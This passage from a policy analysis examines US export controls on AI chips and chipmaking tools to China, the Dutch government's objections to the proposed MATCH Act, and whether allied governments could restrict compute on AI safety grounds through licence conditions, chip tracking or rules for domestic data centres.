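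The House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records on 19 November 2026. They show that the Commerce Department approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million, so officials approved roughly a quarter. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after the Commerce Department had approved their licences.

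Far fewer chips may have reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". But the approvals are what matter to an ally deciding whether to give up sales, because they show what Washington was willing to allow.

Congress was trying to tighten the rules. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on 10 November that lawmakers might add three chip measures to the annual defence bill. One is the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales to China for at least 18 months of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. He was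 the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed. Reiners lists the MATCH Act among the three, although Senator Gallego was still suggesting days later that it might have to wait.

Sjoerdsma told parliament that Washington was demanding tighter controls from its allies while still letting some advanced AI chips go to China. "That doesn't add up," he said. American officials were reviewing sales of finished H200 chips to China case by case, as the Dutch do with ASML's sales. The MATCH Act would nevertheless require the Dutch to presume denial for a tool that helps make chips.

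A government could reasonably sell chips to China and withhold the tools to make them, with the same aim of keeping Chinese developers dependent on foreign suppliers. Washington can stop selling chips next year, but a lithography machine keeps making them for many years and helps China learn to do without those suppliers. The MATCH Act's supporters in Congress are also not obviously hypocritical, since lawmakers were advancing it alongside a bill to restrict American sales. Sjoerdsma's complaint is fair mainly as a criticism of the administration. It would be weaker if Congress passed both bills, but would still have some force because the H200 would remain available under licence.

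### Weighing the causes

Allies have raised four main objections to the bill. Looking at what Washington would have to change to meet each one is one way to tell whether they stem from the split over AI safety.

| Objection | Who raised it | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Dutch cabinet, Šefčovič | Controls that each government adopts and licenses itself |
| Lost revenue | Dutch cabinet, ASML | A shorter list of tools, and freedom to service old ones |
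| Faster Chinese substitution | ASML and, in similar terms, the Dutch parliament | Leaving older tools on sale |
| Unequal sacrifice | Sjoerdsma | Fewer American chip sales to China |

An American warning about AI catastrophe would meet none of them. Sjoerdsma did not mention AI safety in his written answers in May and June, although he had every reason to list all his arguments.

Sovereignty is the most consistent objection and one of the oldest. Dutch members of parliament complained about the reach of US rules in 2023, when both governments still used the AI safety language of Bletchley. A cabinet answer in the 2024–25 records of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, already describes export policy as country-neutral and based on national security, as Sjoerdsma did in 2026. However, sovereignty doesn't explain why the Dutch objected so much more loudly in 2026. They had accepted American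 pressure in September 2024, when ASML expected no financial effect.

Money explains more of the change. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+. ASML could bear such a loss better than before, since Quell reports record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion, more than double the year before. But Dutch objections grew as the bill's chances improved, even though ASML was becoming richer and less dependent on China, which suggests that the loss of control also mattered.

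The argument about substitution is harder to judge. Dassen and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, both warned that restrictions would push China to develop rival machines sooner. They may be right, but ASML has an interest in saying so, and China has had strong reasons to build its own tools since 2022. IO+ also reports that Chinese factories' output of working chips would decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, so the restrictions would hurt China's chip production first, even if they encouraged rival machines later. The substitution argument probably did not cause the Dutch refusal, because it also applied to the 2023 controls, which the Dutch adopted.

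Fear of Chinese retaliation may matter more than ministers admit. Reiners thinks Beijing would readily punish the Netherlands as a warning to others, and China's rare-earth controls in 2025 hurt European companies even though the dispute was mainly with Washington. Sjoerdsma declined to speculate about Chinese countermeasures, but a minister would decline whether or not they worried him.

The best argument that the safety split played some role builds on Reiners' observation that European governments do not share Washington's interest in undermining China's AI sector, and that the EU even benefits from having Chinese competitors to the closed American models. A government convinced that careless developers could cause a catastrophe would be warier of that competition and might accept losses at ASML to slow it down. Washington stopped making that case to its allies in 2025, but the EU kept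 regulating catastrophic risk under its own law and could have made the case itself. Instead, it opposed the MATCH Act, and as far as the public record shows, no EU government proposed a narrower control on safety grounds as an alternative.

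## Leading: whether allies could restrict compute on safety grounds themselves

An ally leads on compute when it restricts chips, chipmaking tools or large-scale computing on safety grounds, either before Washington does or without Washington doing so at all. The EU regulates advanced models because of catastrophic risk, but its AI Act does not limit how many chips anyone may buy. The Dutch government restricts who may buy chipmaking tools, but its reasons are military use and dependence on other countries. As of December 2026, no allied government is known to have restricted compute because advanced AI might be dangerous in anyone's hands.

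Allies came closest to moving first on EUV machines, which have been under export control since 2019, three years before the broad American rules. But that was four years before the first safety summit. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the later Dutch controls on immersion machines. Dylan concluded that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure. One former US official said the Netherlands did it "because the United States was forcing them to".

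Allies already lead on rules for AI models, and Britain is among the leaders in testing those models. None of them has tried restricting chips on safety grounds, so it is unclear whether they could lead on that too.

### The case for allied leadership

The argument that they could runs like this:

1. Allied companies make things that AI developers need and that nobody else can soon supply.
2. Allied governments already accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
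3. If these governments acted together, Washington and Beijing would find it hard to punish them.
4. They could therefore limit compute on safety grounds, and they have a reason to.

The claim about supply is largely true. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines would be hard to break because the light source alone has more than 450,000 components, according to Dylan. Canon has worked for years on a rival method that stamps circuits onto the wafer, but the stamps still wear out too quickly. Japan's strength is partly in materials. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major suppliers of silicon wafers, and firms such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are important in photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in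 the chip supply chain where one region has over 65 percent of the world market.

High demand for ASML's machines adds to this leverage. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reported that customers kept raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) describes the machines as a potential "weapon" for cutting a country off from advanced AI chips.

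But being hard to replace does not guarantee leverage. Dylan argues that a middle power must also be able to hurt the leading power more than it hurts itself, and to withstand the leading power's response. ASML is weak on both counts. Its EUV light sources come from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, some of its inspection tools come from San Jose, and it makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. None of the former American officials Dylan interviewed cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying the foreign direct product rule. The Biden administration held back mainly because it valued its alliances.

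These interviews are good evidence about the Netherlands acting alone, although former officials may remember having more control than they did. They are weaker evidence about a coalition. If Japan withheld photoresists and South Korea withheld memory while the Dutch withheld machines, Washington would have a much bigger problem than it had in 2023.

Allied governments have acknowledged the risk, but giving up sales to reduce it would be much harder. Japan and South Korea have been unwilling to impose serious fines even on AI developers. Leicht adds in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that leaders of middle powers now often regard their past attempts to export values through legislation as a damaging mistake.

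How hard a coalition would be to punish depends on whether it would hold together. A member that broke ranks could gain a lot, more easily in some products than in others. No other country could take over ASML's EUV sales, but if Samsung and SK Hynix held back high-bandwidth memory, their American competitor Micron could raise its prices and win customers. ORF Middle East points out that Japan and South Korea also depend on ASML, so they would have reason to worry about the Dutch using that dependence as a weapon, even for a cause they supported.

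Washington might also object to the coalition itself. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the summit statement on AI's opportunities. Reuters, which reported the draft in August, could not establish whether it would be sent. According to the draft, a country cannot take part in both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". This was probably aimed at a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover an allied agreement on chips.

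### What the published proposals ask of chip-producing states

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligent AI would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

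Chip-producing states would have to accept a great deal:

- **Factories.** Inspectors would monitor the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, and follow the finished chips through testing, packaging and sale until someone installed them in a declared facility.
- **Halts.** A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
- **Tools.** Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking tools would not, and each one would need the consent of every member of an executive council.

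The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so the Netherlands would have no vote and could sell an EUV machine to Taiwan or South Korea only if both Washington and Beijing agreed. Taiwan could not easily sign the treaty because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

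The draft would restrict compute on safety grounds far more than any existing law does, but under it, allies would follow two superpowers instead of one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Two other proposals also draw on nuclear policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", mainly to keep them from rogue actors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the states that control chip exports. Members could withhold the best chips from any "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by not regulating them. This agreement comes closer to allied leadership because it would use existing export controls for safety. But the same paper describes a US-led project to develop frontier AI with allies, so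 its plans also depend on Washington.

Conjecture and ControlAI, which campaign on the risk of extinction from AI, have published a plan for an agreement that could start without a superpower. Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, restrict imports of AI services from them, and escalate to sanctions and embargoes if a country kept developing dangerous systems. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population.

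The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have more than 20 percent of world output but only about 9 percent of world population. To meet the population condition, the coalition would need India, or several other large developing countries, before it could restrict any chips. Leicht considers the plan honest about what it would take to constrain the superpowers, but thinks it offers "great rewards for defection" and that it would be impossible to persuade such different governments to accept it.

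Other writers want allies to use their position in the chip supply chain for their own benefit. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that allies keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to the most advanced AI, and be willing to supply China instead if Washington refuses. Under its plan, allies would also demand a pause or slowdown if one country seemed to be heading for total dominance. However, the threat to supply China is a way of bargaining over access, and carrying it out would undo the existing controls. Chatham House is more cautious and advises middle powers to specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML.

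Most of this work is about how middle powers can avoid dependence, and Brookings advises them not to use their chokepoints to exert pressure. The proposals that do aim to prevent a catastrophe usually give Washington a central role, and no allied government appears to have taken up any of them.

### A licence condition worked through

A milder measure than these shows more clearly what allies could achieve. Suppose the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea agreed to license exports of EUV tools and high-bandwidth memory only if the AI developers at the end of the supply chain reported every training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold in South Korea's AI law, to allied safety institutes. This condition would not limit what developers could train.

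The Dutch could attach the condition to EUV licences. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes the machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV scanners, though Japan does not make the scanners themselves. South Korea would first have to control exports of the memory under its own law, which it could probably do with the powers it gained in 2024.

The condition would first reach the companies that buy EUV machines. heise online's *Lithography systems* names TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron among ASML's customers. None of them is a leading AI developer, so they would have to pass the condition on. TSMC would write it into its contracts with Nvidia, Nvidia into its contracts with cloud companies, and the cloud companies into theirs with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The route through memory makers is shorter because they deal directly with chip designers.

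Reporting would take companies little effort. The EU already requires developers to notify the Commission of models above its lower threshold, and Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations until Trump rescinded it. If Washington did not object, most companies would probably comply. The allies would then know more about who was training very large models, including models that never reach the European market.

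If the developers refused, or Washington told them to refuse, the allies would have to start withholding licences. Withholding memory would have an effect first, because manufacturers need it for every AI chip they finish and would run short once their stocks were gone. Withholding EUV machines would take much longer to have an effect. ASML's *Financial performance* gives the number of machines it counted as sold in 2024 and 2025, and ASML (2026) gives its production plans as of July.

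| Year | EUV machines | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 44 | Sales |
| 2025 | 48 | Sales |
| 2026 | About 65 | Capacity for standard machines, without the newest type |
| 2027 | About 85 | Planned increase of 30 percent |
| 2028 | About 110 | A further 30 percent, still under study |

If the allies withheld every EUV machine due in 2027, chipmakers would still have about 157 from the previous three years, plus all the older ones, so they could keep producing at the rate they had reached by the end of 2026. The 85 missing machines would be 35 percent of the 242 due from 2024 through 2027, and a smaller share of the total once older machines are counted. Chipmakers could also shift some capacity from phone processors to AI chips. AI computing would therefore keep growing during a year-long embargo, but more slowly.

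Developers could also use the chips they have already installed. A data centre with 100,000 of them could reach 10^26 operations in about a month. Sites with that much computing power already exist, and their owners could complete a dozen such runs a year without buying another chip, so Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a run of about 10^25 operations could do what 10^26 did at the start, so the allies would have to keep lowering their threshold.

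The foreign direct product rule would not help Washington much against a Dutch cut-off of EUV deliveries, because it lets Washington block a sale but cannot make ASML deliver a machine. The US government could stop Cymer from sending light sources to the Netherlands, but then ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone, including Intel and the factories that make Nvidia's chips. Dylan calls a Dutch cut-off "mutually assured destruction at best", and that would be broadly true of an American cut-off of light sources too.

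Washington would more likely respond elsewhere. Brookings lists several options: conditions on licences for advanced processors, stricter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships, and trade measures under Section 232, a US law allowing tariffs on national security grounds. It expects such a reaction even to a cooperative allied effort to build AI capacity, so imposing a condition on American developers would probably provoke a stronger one. Washington could also refuse to renew the annual approvals for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China.

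The allies could therefore probably get the reports if Washington thought them too minor to fight over. If Washington did fight, withholding memory chips would give the allies some quick leverage, but they would have to accept serious losses before withholding machines made much difference.

### Objections and replies

American developers could fairly complain that the condition affected them more than their Chinese competitors. China already cannot buy EUV machines, and American rules restrict its imports of high-bandwidth memory. The condition would reach Chinese developers mainly through finished American chips, such as the H200s that Washington has approved for sale to Tencent and Alibaba. It would not require a Chinese company training on Huawei chips to report anything.

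Supporters could reply that a report does not slow anyone down and that the danger is the same whoever trains the model. Some American developers had called for a slower pace in September. But ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted to keep American limits on China's chip purchases and thought pacing AI development globally would need Chinese cooperation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The objection is therefore fairly weak against a reporting rule but very serious against a limit on training, unless China accepted the same limit.

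Safety institutes do not license exports, but export officials could ask them for advice, and governments could arrange that in months if they wanted to. The legal basis is a harder problem in the Netherlands. EU law would most likely require the government to justify the restrictions on public security grounds, and opponents might ask how a training run in Texas threatens Dutch public security. The government could point to the Bletchley Declaration and the AI Act, but its case would be less familiar than one about military use.

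The Dutch would also weaken their own best argument against the MATCH Act. Sjoerdsma objects to American rules that apply outside the United States, and this condition would apply, through several contracts, to a developer in San Francisco. The Dutch would be setting terms only for their own exports, and a government has a better claim to do that than to set terms for another country's. Still, a minister who had just told Congress that allies must agree on controls would find it awkward to explain why the Netherlands was setting rules for American AI companies.

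Allied governments also want AI chips for their own industries. Brookings reports that Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion in public money. A reporting rule would not reduce these projects' chip supply, but American retaliation could. Conditions on Nvidia's exports would hurt these projects directly, while lost sales at ASML would bring little benefit to anyone in Japan.

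The cost of retaliation would fall on a few companies. ASML expected sales of €43 billion to €45 billion in 2026, and Dylan notes that the company spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. Leicht thinks using such chip leverage would be "economically suicidal". A coalition could promise to share the losses, but it would have to persuade taxpayers in one country to compensate shareholders in another. Beijing would have less reason to retaliate than Washington, since the condition would not name China and would do it little harm, and it might even welcome a quarrel among the allies.

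Leicht also expects political damage in the United States, where voters and officials already associate AI safety with European regulation. If allies tried to govern American developers from abroad, they could make it harder for Americans to win similar rules at home. That risk is hard to measure, but it is a good reason for allies to begin with measures that do not depend on American companies obeying them.

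### Smaller ways to lead

An allied government could start by adding safety evidence to licence decisions it already makes. In their case-by-case reviews, Dutch officials could ask whether the chips will go to developers that follow the EU's safety code or something similar. They would not have to refuse a licence if the developers didn't. This would probably change few decisions, and it would count as leading only if safety evidence could sometimes result in a refusal. But it would give safety institutes a reason to study the supply chain, and export officials a reason to talk to them.

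Joint chip tracking would be more useful. Scher and colleagues list it among the steps governments could take before any treaty, along with common security standards for the supply chain and research on chips that can report their location or the kind of work they do. They think mechanisms robust against a capable government would take another two to five years to develop. Simple record-keeping could start sooner. South Korean memory makers know which companies buy their high-bandwidth memory, and allied governments could pool such records to estimate how many AI chips exist and who received them.

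Washington would probably like much of this, since the AI Action Plan called for location checks on advanced chips to keep them from China. The allies could do the same work for a different reason and share it with the United States. They would be leading if they also tracked chips in friendly countries, including their own, out of concern for what anyone might do with them. The United States might not welcome this, but it would have little ground to object to the allies keeping a register of chips on their own territory.

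Conditions on domestic data centres look the most practical. The European Commission could require anyone using a publicly funded gigafactory for a very large training run to report it in advance and show that safeguards were in place. Japan and South Korea could do the same at computing centres they help fund. Such rules would fully meet the definition of leading, because they would legally limit large-scale access to AI chips and would be adopted for safety reasons, without Washington. They would also be hard to call extraterritorial, because each government would only be setting terms for data centres on its own soil.

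Safety conditions on the allies' own compute would have little direct effect. The planned gigafactories amount to about €30 billion (roughly $35 billion) in public and private investment, while Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Developers that disliked the conditions could train in the United States or the Gulf. The allies would have to offer something in return, such as cheap electricity or public funding, and a more generous offer would add more to the supply of computing power they wanted to control.
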